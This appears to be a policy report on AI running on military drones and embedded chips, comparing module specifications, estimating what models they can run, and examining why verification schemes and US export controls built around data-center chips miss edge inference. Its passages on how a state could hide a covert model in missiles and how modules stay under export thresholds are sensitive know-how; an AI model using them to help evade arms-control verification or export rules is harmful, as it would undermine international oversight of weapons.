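# Military AI on drones, vehicles and sensors, and the limits of verification built around data centers

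## What is edge inference, and why might AI verification miss it?

Edge inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model on a device in the field, such as a drone, missile, vehicle or sensor, without a link to a data center. Armed forces want it to recognize objects in camera images, track targets and guide weapons. Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement have mostly focused on the powerful chips in data centers, which inspectors can find and count. Under an agreement based on their proposals, inspectors could miss a good deal of military AI.

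### Training and inference

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an AI model into training, fine-tuning and inference. During training, developers create the model by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, using large amounts of data. Fine-tuning shapes its behavior more closely. Inference is using the model to do work, such as drawing a box labeled "truck" around a vehicle in a photograph. Training one of the largest models occupies thousands of chips for months, while a small vision model can produce an answer on one chip in a fraction of a second.

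Small amounts of computing add up, however, when a model has many users or runs without pause. A model's deployment compute is the computing its owner needs to use the finished model at the desired scale. Bosch (2026), in *Machines that think*, a column for the electronics magazine Bits&Chips, cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that inference will take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025. Deloitte expects almost all of that inference to run in large data centers or on companies' own premises.

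*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on edge inference systems and defenses against them, defines edge inference as running a model on an edge device or server that delivers results without communicating with the cloud. The device answers faster and keeps its data local, but it is limited to its own processor, memory and energy. For a military, this changes how deployment compute grows. Giving another ten thousand staff officers a chatbot requires more data center capacity, while another ten thousand drones with onboard vision come with the extra computing built in.

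### Two kinds of chip

A data-center accelerator is a high-power AI chip that works in large linked groups. Analysts usually measure these chips against Nvidia's H100, converting them into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI puts one supplier's shipments of Google's AI chips at 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

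An embedded module is a small computer with an AI processor that a manufacturer builds into a machine. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit*, a typical entry-level example, costs $399 and draws between 7 and 25 watts. Data-center chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and use far more power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power, equivalent to 15 million H100 chips, needs over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent, more than a small drone's battery could sustain for long.

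The two kinds of chip differ in memory and connections as much as in power. Miller and Lohn (2023), in *Onboard AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that data-center chips have enough memory to hold large models and fast links for splitting one calculation across several chips. Their example is OPT-175B, a large language model that its operators spread over 16 high-performance processors. The Jetson module has 8 gigabytes of memory, and its standard board connects to other machines through ordinary Gigabit Ethernet, according to NVIDIA. A warehouse full of these boards would be a poor substitute for a data center for training a large model, but the slow connection hardly matters for running a small model on one camera feed.

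The two kinds also have different markets. Harack and colleagues estimate that millions to tens of millions of AI-specialized data-center chips are in use, and relatively few large buyers hold most of them. Bosch notes that hundreds of millions of low-power AI processors go into phones and laptops. The market for robot and drone modules is smaller but still open. NVIDIA (2026) counts more than 3 million developers who have built on its robotics products, and its newest entry-level module is intended for machines that include delivery and inspection drones.

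### Why verification starts with data-center chips

States may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same. In the literature on this problem, the prover is the state that tries to show it is complying, and the verifier is the state or international body that checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. Under some agreements, every state would be both prover and verifier.

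AI depends on skilled people, data, algorithms and computing hardware. The first three are hard to verify, because anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, and a state can keep staff who might reveal something away from inspectors. Chips are easier to check because they are physical objects in particular places. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for focusing on computing power because it is necessary for advanced AI, detectable (large-scale development fills whole buildings with equipment), excludable (suppliers can withhold it), quantifiable, and concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Harack and colleagues identify the Dutch firm ASML as another choke point, since it is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print cutting-edge chips.

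Large data centers are also easier to verify because of the electricity they use. One that draws hundreds of megawatts needs substations and cooling, and a state has trouble hiding either from satellites and intelligence services. Outsiders can already make useful estimates of computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

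Proposals for inspection build on these facts. A *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, includes the option of having inspectors visit data centers and count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favors gathering chips into fewer sites, since each site needs its own monitoring and security. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that states keep "data-center-quality" chips only in places such as factories, data centers and storage facilities, except for limited time in transit. Counting chips is not enough, because the same hardware can do many kinds of work, and Harack and colleagues focus mostly on how a prover could show what its chips have computed without revealing secrets.

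Very little of this applies to a module inside a drone. The module is as physical as an accelerator, but it fits in a pocket and runs on a battery. A million Jetson kits running at full power in a million different places would together draw 25 megawatts, a quarter of one percent of Epoch's figure for the world's data-center chips. Withholding them is difficult because the maker's product page directs buyers to Amazon and hobby-electronics shops. A verifier who counted drones would learn the number of airframes but not which AI model each one carries, and the owner can replace that model with a software update. Large-scale computing may not be needed either, since a small model may be enough for a narrow task such as spotting vehicles.

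Supply concentration is the property that carries over best to edge chips, because Nvidia designs both the Jetson and the H100. But a choke point helps a verifier most when the chips go to a few hundred large sites, and much less when they go to many robot makers, camera firms and universities. Analysts who count AI chips also tend to leave out this market. Epoch AI's methodology for Nvidia, for example, excludes gaming processors and chips for self-driving cars.

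Domestic law also tends to focus on training rather than inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice. All of them refer to the computing used to train a model, and none imposes obligations on inference. Ansari then rated twenty mechanisms that governments might use on inference itself. The ratings rest on evidence from commercial providers and treat local devices as a limit on coverage. Even so, Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, as militaries do.

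### Why militaries process on the device

Verification is harder because drones in war often cannot rely on a data center for computing. Armed forces plan for what *Future-Proofing the Tactical Edge* (2025) calls disconnected, intermittent and limited environments, where terrain, enemy interference or poor infrastructure degrades communications. Jamming, the best-known form of interference, reduces the range and usefulness of remotely piloted weapons that depend on radio. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fiber-optic cable. Others carry software that can recognize a target, which may allow them to continue after the link fails.

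Even when the link works, a fast-moving vehicle cannot wait for a distant server before it brakes or turns, and neither can a weapon closing on a moving target. Bandwidth is a separate constraint, because video from hundreds of cameras would overload a battlefield network. A processor beside each camera can instead send a few words and a set of coordinates. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues for the same approach in connected devices generally, in which the device runs the model locally and transmits only the essential findings.

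The risks of relying on wireless links are another reason to put the processor on the device. Miller and Lohn warn that an enemy can intercept or manipulate wireless traffic, or use it to locate the soldier who is transmitting. They also warn that if the enemy destroys a mobile data center or cuts it off, every device that depends on it loses its AI functions.

This independence limits performance and strains the platform's energy supply. Onboard chips perform orders of magnitude fewer calculations than data-center chips, so designers usually use smaller models, and in 2023 Miller and Lohn judged that open-source object detectors were too unreliable for automatic targeting. Models and chips have both improved since then, but the energy problem is harder to solve. A vendor of military AI wrote in TechRadar in 2026 that every processor on a platform competes with propulsion, sensing and communications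 for power. The same article describes a middle tier between the drone and the distant data center, consisting of rugged servers and containerized computers at ground sites. These machines may use much more powerful chips than a drone can carry, but they would not look like data centers from the air.

### What an agreement might miss

If the military value of AI comes mainly from computing in the field rather than in data centers, an agreement whose inspectors check only data centers may not restrain the military uses that matter most.

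Deloitte's forecast measures the quantity of computing across the whole economy, so it doesn't settle the first of these in favor of data centers. Quantity is a poor guide to military value. A guidance module that draws 25 watts for the last minute of a flight uses almost no computing, but it may decide whether the weapon hits. However, somebody had to train the module's model, very possibly on much larger machines, and a military also analyzes intelligence and plans operations, which need not happen on a drone.

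*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance of computing can be effective without being universal. If every new accelerator came with a way to prove how its owner uses it, the unmonitored share of the world's computing would shrink as old chips wore out. This argument works for hardware that the rules will eventually cover, but it is weaker for embedded modules, which could remain outside the rules permanently if those rules applied only to data-center accelerators.

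Even if inspectors cannot see edge inference, it does not necessarily break an agreement. Whether it does depends on what the states have promised.

Under an agreement to limit the size of training runs, a drone that identifies tanks with a small, lawfully trained model would be legal, and inspectors would not detect it. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale computing out of their proposals, partly because checking it would mean intruding on consumer hardware, though they concede that an advanced model might be dangerous even without wide deployment. Harack and colleagues similarly say that exempting weaker hardware makes an agreement much easier to implement but leaves a significant proportion of AI work ungoverned, at least at first.

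Suppose that one of these states secretly trains a model above the limit and installs a reduced version in its missiles. The state broke the agreement when it trained the model, so inspectors who detected the training run would have caught the violation without opening any missiles. If they missed it, the missiles would let the state benefit from its covert model (one that a state trains or keeps in breach of an agreement and hides from the verifier) without using a data center.

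A ban on weapons that choose their own targets, however, would forbid inference on the device itself, so counting accelerators would reveal almost nothing about compliance. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-center computing verifiable. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expect the same effort to raise verifiability only from "very limited" to "limited".

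## What can a chip small enough for a drone run?

A module that draws 25 watts can run an object detector on live video while leaving most of its capacity unused. It can also run a language model of about 8 billion parameters faster than most people read, but it cannot hold the leading AI companies' largest models. Power, memory size and memory read speed explain most of these differences.

### Power, memory size and memory bandwidth

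On a camera drone with an 80-watt-hour battery and a half-hour flight time, a 25-watt module would use 12.5 watt-hours per flight, nearly a sixth of the battery. A 130-watt module would use 65, leaving only 15 for everything else, including the motors. Nearly all the electricity a module uses turns into heat, which is hard to remove from a small sealed body. Designers therefore cap the power and accept a slower chip. When NVIDIA added a 25-watt mode to its Jetson Orin Nano, previously limited to 15 watts, the graphics processor's clock rose from 635 to 1,020 megahertz.

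A chip's memory limits which models it can run. A model's parameters, also called weights, must be in memory while it runs, and developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs 16 gigabytes (GB), twice what the Orin Nano has. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 8 bits the same model needs 8 GB, which leaves no room for the operating system, the camera images or the text the model is working on. At 4 bits it needs 4 GB, so it fits.

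Quantization makes a model somewhat less accurate, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and every weight has to be rounded to one of them. Software limits the loss by giving each small group of weights its own scale. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series* (Pathak, 2025) describes hardware support for this method in NVIDIA's largest robot module.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its processor each second. Data-center accelerators use expensive memory stacked close to the processor. Most embedded modules use the low-power kind found in phones, which is many times slower. Bandwidth seldom matters much for vision models, but it usually determines how fast language models run.

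### Why peak TOPS misleads

Makers advertise embedded chips by their peak TOPS (trillions of operations per second), which is how fast the arithmetic units could work if data always arrived on time. Makers don't all count operations the same way.

The largest discrepancy comes from sparsity. A developer can set some of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, and a chip built for this will skip the multiplications by zero. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as work done, which doubles the headline figure. The Orin Nano's 67 TOPS is a sparse figure, and its dense figure, which applies to a model without the zeros, is 33. A footnote in NVIDIA's H100 datasheet also says that the chip's headline speeds fall by half without sparsity. A developer who has not pruned a model in the right pattern gets the dense speed at best, and US export rules also use the dense figure.

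A chip's speed also depends on precision, since it can usually do twice as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. In dense 8-bit operations, by Pathak's figures, the Jetson Thor robot module reaches 517 trillion operations per second (TOPS), about a quarter of the H100 data-center chip's 1,979. Thor's advertised 2,070 TOPS is about half the H100's 3,958 sparse 8-bit TOPS, but Thor's figure counts sparse 4-bit operations.

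Even a correctly matched figure can be a poor predictor of performance on real work. CNX Software's *Rockchip RK1820/RK1828 SO-DIMM and M.2 LLM/VLM AI accelerator modules, devkits, and benchmarks* (2025) reports that in tests on two standard vision networks, the RK1828, a Chinese accelerator with 20 TOPS, brought no gain over the 6-TOPS processor already built into the host chip. Turing Pi, which sells boards for the host chip, notes that the chip's processors all share one external memory, and that moving an image through that memory one extra time can matter more than additional peak speed.

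### Current hardware

The table covers chips that draw about 2.5 to 130 watts, with an H100 for scale. The low end includes the Israeli company Hailo's Hailo-10H, which Raspberry Pi sells on a board with 8 GB of memory, and a module that Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021) describes as half the size of a credit card. The RK1828 figures come from Geniatech, a module vendor. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* gives the specifications of the Orin Nano 2, which NVIDIA announced in August 2026 and expects to ship in the first half of 2027.

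| Chip | Peak speed (TOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hailo-10H | 40 at 4 bits, 20 at 8 bits | 8 GB on Raspberry Pi's board | – | 2.5 W typical | Hailo, Raspberry Pi |
| Huawei Atlas 200 | 22 at 8 bits | 4 or 8 GB | 51 GB/s | 5.5 W typical | Huawei |
| Rockchip RK1828 | 20 at 8 bits | 5 GB | 1,024 GB/s | about 5 W | Geniatech |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 67 sparse, 33 dense | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | NVIDIA |
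| Jetson Orin Nano 2 | 78 | 8 GB | 120 GB/s | 15–40 W | Electronic Design |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 275 | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | NVIDIA |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 2,070 sparse and 1,035 dense at 4 bits; 517 dense at 8 bits | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | NVIDIA, Pathak |
| H100 (data center) | 3,958 sparse, 1,979 dense at 8 bits | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | up to 700 W | NVIDIA |

The single figures for the Orin Nano 2 and AGX Orin are probably for sparse computation, since NVIDIA also advertises the Orin Nano by its sparse figure.

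Thor has more memory than an H100 but only about a twelfth of the bandwidth, so Pathak's statement that Thor's bandwidth is on par with modern data-center accelerators is not true of the H100. According to Forlinx's *RK1820/RK1828 AI Accelerator Development Guide*, the 5-watt RK1828 has only 5 GB of memory, but Rockchip stacks it directly on the processor, which gives the chip nearly a third of an H100's bandwidth. The RK1828 is a coprocessor that needs a host chip, so a complete system draws more than 5 watts.

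### Vision, navigation and sensor fusion

A small object detector, the kind of model that draws a labeled box around a vehicle, needs roughly 10 to 30 billion operations for each frame. At 30 frames a second, the total is:

- 10 billion × 30 = 0.3 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 TOPS
- 30 billion × 30 = 0.9 trillion operations per second, or 0.9 TOPS

The Orin Nano's dense peak is 33 TOPS, so the detector needs 1 to 3 percent of it. Chips never sustain their peak, but an Orin Nano running at a tenth of it could still run three of the heavier detectors at once.

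Huawei's specification is consistent with this estimate. The company rates its 22-TOPS module, which typically draws 5.5 watts, for real-time analysis of 20 high-definition video streams at 25 frames a second, or 500 frames a second in total. That leaves at most 44 billion operations for each frame. Huawei's *Atlas 200 AI Accelerator Module* lists its uses as intelligent cameras, robots and drones. A limit on chip speed strict enough to rule out this workload would therefore also cover many security cameras.

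The estimate assumes images about 640 pixels square, the usual input for detectors of this size. The number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. A 4K frame has about 20 times as many pixels, so searching all of it at full resolution would take about 6 to 18 TOPS. That is within the Orin Nano's dense peak but leaves little room for other work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the Hailo-10H can also run a medium-size object detector on 4K video.

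Tracking means following the same object from one frame to the next. The simplest trackers compare the positions of the detector's boxes and predict where each will appear next, which takes very little computing. Others also compare what the objects look like, to tell two similar vehicles apart after one has passed behind a tree. They run a second small network on each box, so the computing they need rises with the number of objects.

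An aircraft without satellite navigation can estimate its position by matching its camera images against stored images of the terrain. It doesn't need to match every frame, because its motion sensors track its movement between estimates. NVIDIA measured the Orin Nano at 126 images a second on DINOv2, a general-purpose network that converts images into sets of numbers software can compare. Matching once a second with a network of that size would use a small part of the module's processing time. The map can be kept in ordinary flash storage.

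Sensor fusion combines readings from several instruments, such as cameras, radar and motion sensors, into one estimate of where things are. Merging a few positions and speeds takes little computation. Fusion takes more when every sensor feeds its own neural network, and designers of larger vehicles often want many sensors. Thor accepts up to 20 cameras through one of its interfaces and has four 25-gigabit network links.

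These programs have to share a chip without delaying one another, and the chip's average speed is a poor guide to whether they can. JetsonHacks' *Jetson Orin Nano 2* (2026) explains that Jetson modules use processor cores intended to finish a task within a predictable time, because a robot's controls depend on that timing. Thor can also divide its graphics processor into two isolated parts, so that a critical program keeps running if another fails.

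Vision-language models need much more computing power. They take an image and a written question and reply in text, so a user can ask about things that nobody trained a detector to find. NVIDIA tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on the Orin Nano, and they produced between 0.6 and 21.6 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. One model with 4 billion parameters produced 5.1 tokens a second, so it would need about five seconds to write a 25-token sentence. An aircraft flying at 20 meters a second would cover 100 meters in that time. A model that slow could describe a scene for an operator, but it would be of little use for steering.

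Some newer detectors fall between the two. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, ran at about 6 frames a second on the same module.

### The speed limit on language models

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory, so the bandwidth sets a ceiling:

**maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights**

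The formula gives a ceiling of about 25 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on the Orin Nano (102 GB per second ÷ 4 GB). NVIDIA measured 19 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about three-quarters of that ceiling. For the same size of model, the ceiling is about 51 on the AGX Orin, 68 on Thor and 840 on the H100.

The arithmetic units are mostly idle while the language model generates tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion, so 19 tokens a second require only 0.3 TOPS, the same as the lighter of the two detectors above. But the chip has to read the language model's 8 billion parameters for each token, whereas a small detector has only around 10 million, which the chip can easily read 30 times a second.

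NVIDIA's software update for the Orin Nano allows a rough test of this explanation, since it raised the chip's speeds without changing the hardware. Dense TOPS rose by 65 percent and memory bandwidth by 50 percent. Five of the seven vision networks NVIDIA tested became at least 60 percent faster, about in line with the increase in TOPS. The two largest language models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, became only 37 and 28 percent faster, respectively. Smaller language models gained more, so the difference between vision and language models isn't perfectly consistent.

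The formula can also help check manufacturers' claims. NVIDIA says the Orin Nano 2 has twice the inference performance of its predecessor, and Electronic Design reports that this refers to tokens per second. But its memory bandwidth is only 18 percent higher. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the new ceiling would be 30 tokens a second, short of the 38 needed to double the predecessor's measured 19. The doubling must therefore depend on other models or on methods that generate more tokens from each reading of the weights.

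In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the larger model checks them together, so one pass through the larger model's weights can yield more than one token. Pathak puts the gain at three times or more on Thor, as long as the small model's guesses are usually right. Batching helps when many people use a model at once, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests. Data centers depend on batching, but a drone with one camera and one operator has much less to batch.

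Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so the chip has far less to read. All 30 billion still have to be in memory, and at 4 bits they take up 15 GB, more than the Orin Nano 2's 8 GB. Deepu Talla, NVIDIA's head of robotics, told Electronic Design that compact frontier models usually have between 5 and 30 billion parameters. Only the lower part of that range fits on the Orin Nano 2.

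Faster memory can raise the maximum speed at which a chip runs a model. Geniatech says the RK1828 runs a 7-billion-parameter model at 56 tokens a second, about two and a half times what NVIDIA measured for a model of that size on the Orin Nano. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the RK1828 could reach nearly 300 tokens a second, so something else is slowing it down. For models small enough to fit in the chip's memory, the slow memory that limited earlier modules may not be a lasting obstacle.

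### Why a frontier model does not fit

The largest frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. Storing them would need the memory of 63 Orin Nanos or seven H100s, and processing requests would need more.

If an Orin Nano had that much memory but kept its present bandwidth, a model that uses all its weights for every token would take about five seconds per token. Reading the weights from flash storage as needed would take more than two minutes per token, because the module's fastest connection to a storage drive carries about 4 GB a second. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a twentieth of its weights for each token would cut this to about six seconds, which is too slow to hold a conversation, let alone fly a drone.

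More aggressive quantization doesn't solve the problem. Even at one bit per parameter, the fewest possible, a trillion parameters would take up 125 GB, and the model would probably lose much of its capability.

A larger platform, such as a truck or ship, could power four Thor modules, which together have 512 GB of memory and draw up to 520 watts. They could barely store a trillion-parameter model, and might produce about ten tokens a second if the model used a twentieth of its weights for each token. This would be an awkward and expensive way to serve one user. Still, the claim that frontier models need a data center holds for small drones but is less true of an army's other equipment.

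### How soon frontier performance reaches small hardware

Models of a given size keep improving, so a small chip can eventually run a model that matches an earlier frontier model. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long this takes for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card that then cost under $2,500. The best open models that fit on one card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier, based on tests of science and general knowledge, a composite index, and rankings from users' votes. Epoch warned that developers may tune small models to particular tests, so the delay in real use could be somewhat longer.

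That remains the newest such measurement for a single consumer chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its research on models that anyone can download, includes no update among studies published up to October 2026. The later studies cover open models of any size, most of which need far more than one gaming card. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. The lag was six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

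Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, expected the abilities of GLM 5.2, a large open Chinese model, to fit on an RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. This is one speaker's projection, but if it is right, the full delay from the frontier to a single card would be well over the year that Epoch measured, because GLM 5.2 was probably some months behind the frontier already.

Using a gaming card as a stand-in for a drone's computer also overstates what the drone can run. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory with a bandwidth of about 1,800 GB a second, and it can draw 575 watts. A 15-watt module has perhaps a fifteenth of the bandwidth. It has a quarter of the memory, which is too little to load the 30-billion-parameter models behind many of Epoch's results.

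Epoch's data do include some models small enough for an Orin Nano. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the help of a much larger one, that scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 60 percent only seven or eight months earlier, in September and October 2024. By May 2025, however, OpenAI's best model had reached 83 percent.

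The small model gets its score by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answers. If a hard question takes 10,000 tokens, an Orin Nano running at 19 tokens a second, its speed at 25 watts, needs almost nine minutes. The gaming card could in principle finish in under half a minute. The Orin Nano would be slower if limited to 15 watts, but NVIDIA says the upcoming Orin Nano 2 will need only 15 watts to match its predecessor's performance.

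Other comparisons give quite different delays. The investor Tunguz counts 23 months between OpenAI's GPT-4o and a phone-size model with a similar score, though only on one coding test. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that models running on local hardware equaled or beat frontier models on 71 percent of single-turn chat and reasoning queries in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2023. These queries, each a single question with a single answer, are the easiest case for a small model. Frontier models now work for hours on long tasks, where small errors accumulate and the model must keep more and more text in memory.

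These figures give some indication of how soon a drone might interpret a complicated order or explain what it sees. They are almost no help in assessing terminal guidance, because none of the tests involves finding a vehicle in an infrared image or tracking a target through smoke. Terminal guidance uses small vision networks that already fit on chips drawing a few watts.

The most awkward result for a verifier may be how much a module can improve after purchase. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26 percent on the same science questions. Ten months later, DeepSeek's model scored 61 percent with about the same number of parameters. The same 8 GB module could run either model.

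## Which embedded chips do export controls reach?

The main US export rule on AI chips does not cover the modules that fit in drones. NVIDIA's fastest robot module, Jetson Thor, comes within 14 percent of the rule's performance limit, while the entry-level Orin Nano reaches about an eighteenth of it. Other US rules forbid most sales of such modules to Russia and to many military buyers, but they depend on sellers knowing where a $399 product will end up. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding a Jetson module in a Russian missile.

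### The text of ECCN 3A090

US exporters give each product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which helps determine where they need a license to send it. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090. A February 2025 correction from the US Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives the entry in full. It ranks chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

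**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets conventionally count this as two operations, so the advertised TOPS is usually twice the MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

An exporter has to add up the performance of all the processing units on the chip. If the chip works at several precisions, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP. Only dense figures count, so the exporter leaves out the doubling that makers get from sparsity. The entry's example is a limit of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

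The second measure is performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. (Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts.) Without it, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from smaller chips that each stayed below 4,800. The two measures combine as follows:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
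| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 and 400 square millimeters of silicon has a performance density of 6, so it falls under 3A090.a. A chip with the same TPP and 1,000 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 2.4 and falls under 3A090.b.

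For embedded chips, the most important part of the entry is Note 2, which exempts any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800, whatever its performance density. A chip for robots or games that reaches 4,800 falls under the rule, though the 2025 text lets exporters use certain license exceptions for it.

The bureau has amended the entry at least twice since February 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) only moved a date for chip designers from April to December 2026. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed which destinations require a license and how chip factories must vet their customers' designs. Neither the bureau's summary of that rule nor the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim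 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists a change to the thresholds or to Note 2, so both appear to remain in force.

### TPP from a drone module to an H100

The dense speeds of the chips compared earlier give these values:

| Chip | Dense peak | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockchip RK1828 | 20 TOPS at 8 bits | 160 | 3% |
| Huawei Atlas 200 | 22 TOPS at 8 bits | 176 | 4% |
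| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 33 TOPS at 8 bits | 264 | 6% |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | about 137 TOPS at 8 bits | about 1,100 | 23% |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 1,035 TOPS at 4 bits | 4,140 | 86% |
| H100 (data center) | 1,979 TOPS at 8 bits | 15,832 | 330% |

The AGX Orin value assumes that the chip's advertised 275 TOPS is a sparse figure. The two values for Chinese chips assume that the advertised speeds are dense, so the true values may be lower.

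Thor's TPP takes the most care to calculate, because NVIDIA's specification gives the advertised 2,070 TOPS for sparse computation. Treating that figure as dense would give a TPP of 8,280, far over the limit, while the dense speed gives 4,140. As a check, the 8-bit speed gives almost the same result (517 × 8 = 4,136).

Thor is also the only embedded module in the table that needs Note 2 to stay outside the rule. An Orin Nano or AGX Orin has a TPP below 1,600, the lowest threshold in the entry, so it would be outside the rule even if NVIDIA sold it for data centers. Thor has a TPP of 4,140, so it could avoid both paragraphs only if its silicon covered more than about 2,590 square millimeters, several times the area of the largest ordinary chips. The same silicon would need a license for China if NVIDIA had designed or marketed it for data centers.

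The exemption depends more on the seller's intentions than on the buyer's. Four Thor modules have a combined TPP of 16,560, slightly more than one H100, yet each remains exempt. Like the smaller Jetsons, they would be a poor substitute for the H100 in training, but they could run models in four separate vehicles.

Thor is close enough to the limit that export controls could soon affect robot makers. A successor only 16 percent faster at the same precision would reach 4,800. NVIDIA would then have to cap the chip's peak speed, rely on a license exception, or apply for licenses to sell it in China. A successor to the Orin Nano would need 18 times the current dense speed to reach the limit.

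### What the 2026 rules changed

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse applications to send 3A090 chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. It gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H100 is also below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 3,350 GB a second.

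To qualify for the easier review, the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese customer must have procedures to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance. Shipments from third countries remain under the presumption of denial.

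None of this affects drone modules, because they never needed a 3A090 license. The new policy does narrow the difference between the embedded and data center markets, because a Chinese data center can now apply for an H200 with some chance of success. A civilian robotics company in China could already order an Orin Nano without a US license application.

The November 2026 rule concerns Chinese companies that rent computing abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau thus counts the total computing a customer gets, which the per-chip thresholds do not measure. But the calculation covers only 3A090 chips and related products in data centers, so the rule would not apply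 to some 45,000 drones with an Orin Nano each, which would have the same combined TPP.

Both rules follow from how the bureau describes the danger. In the original January 2025 version of *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which it corrected in February, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that frontier AI could improve autonomous weapons and argued that developing such abilities takes enough processing power to require advanced chips. It had also tightened the thresholds in 2023 after learning that chips outside the rule were nearly as good for training. These rules contain a good deal about the computers that might help design an autonomous weapon and very little about the computer inside it.

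Complete drones come under separate export rules, which the United States eased in August 2026. This could allow more onboard processors to be legally exported inside drones without any change to the chip controls in 3A090.

### The lighter classes and what still applies

A module outside 3A090 still has a classification. Makers and distributors usually list embedded boards under 5A992.c, which covers mass-market products that use encryption, or 4A994.l, which covers computers and assemblies that contain moderately fast chips. The chips themselves can fall under 3A991.p. The original test for 3A991.p was a speed of at least 8 TOPS or a very fast connection to other chips, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The bureau adjusted 3A991.p in 2023 to match its changes to 3A090.

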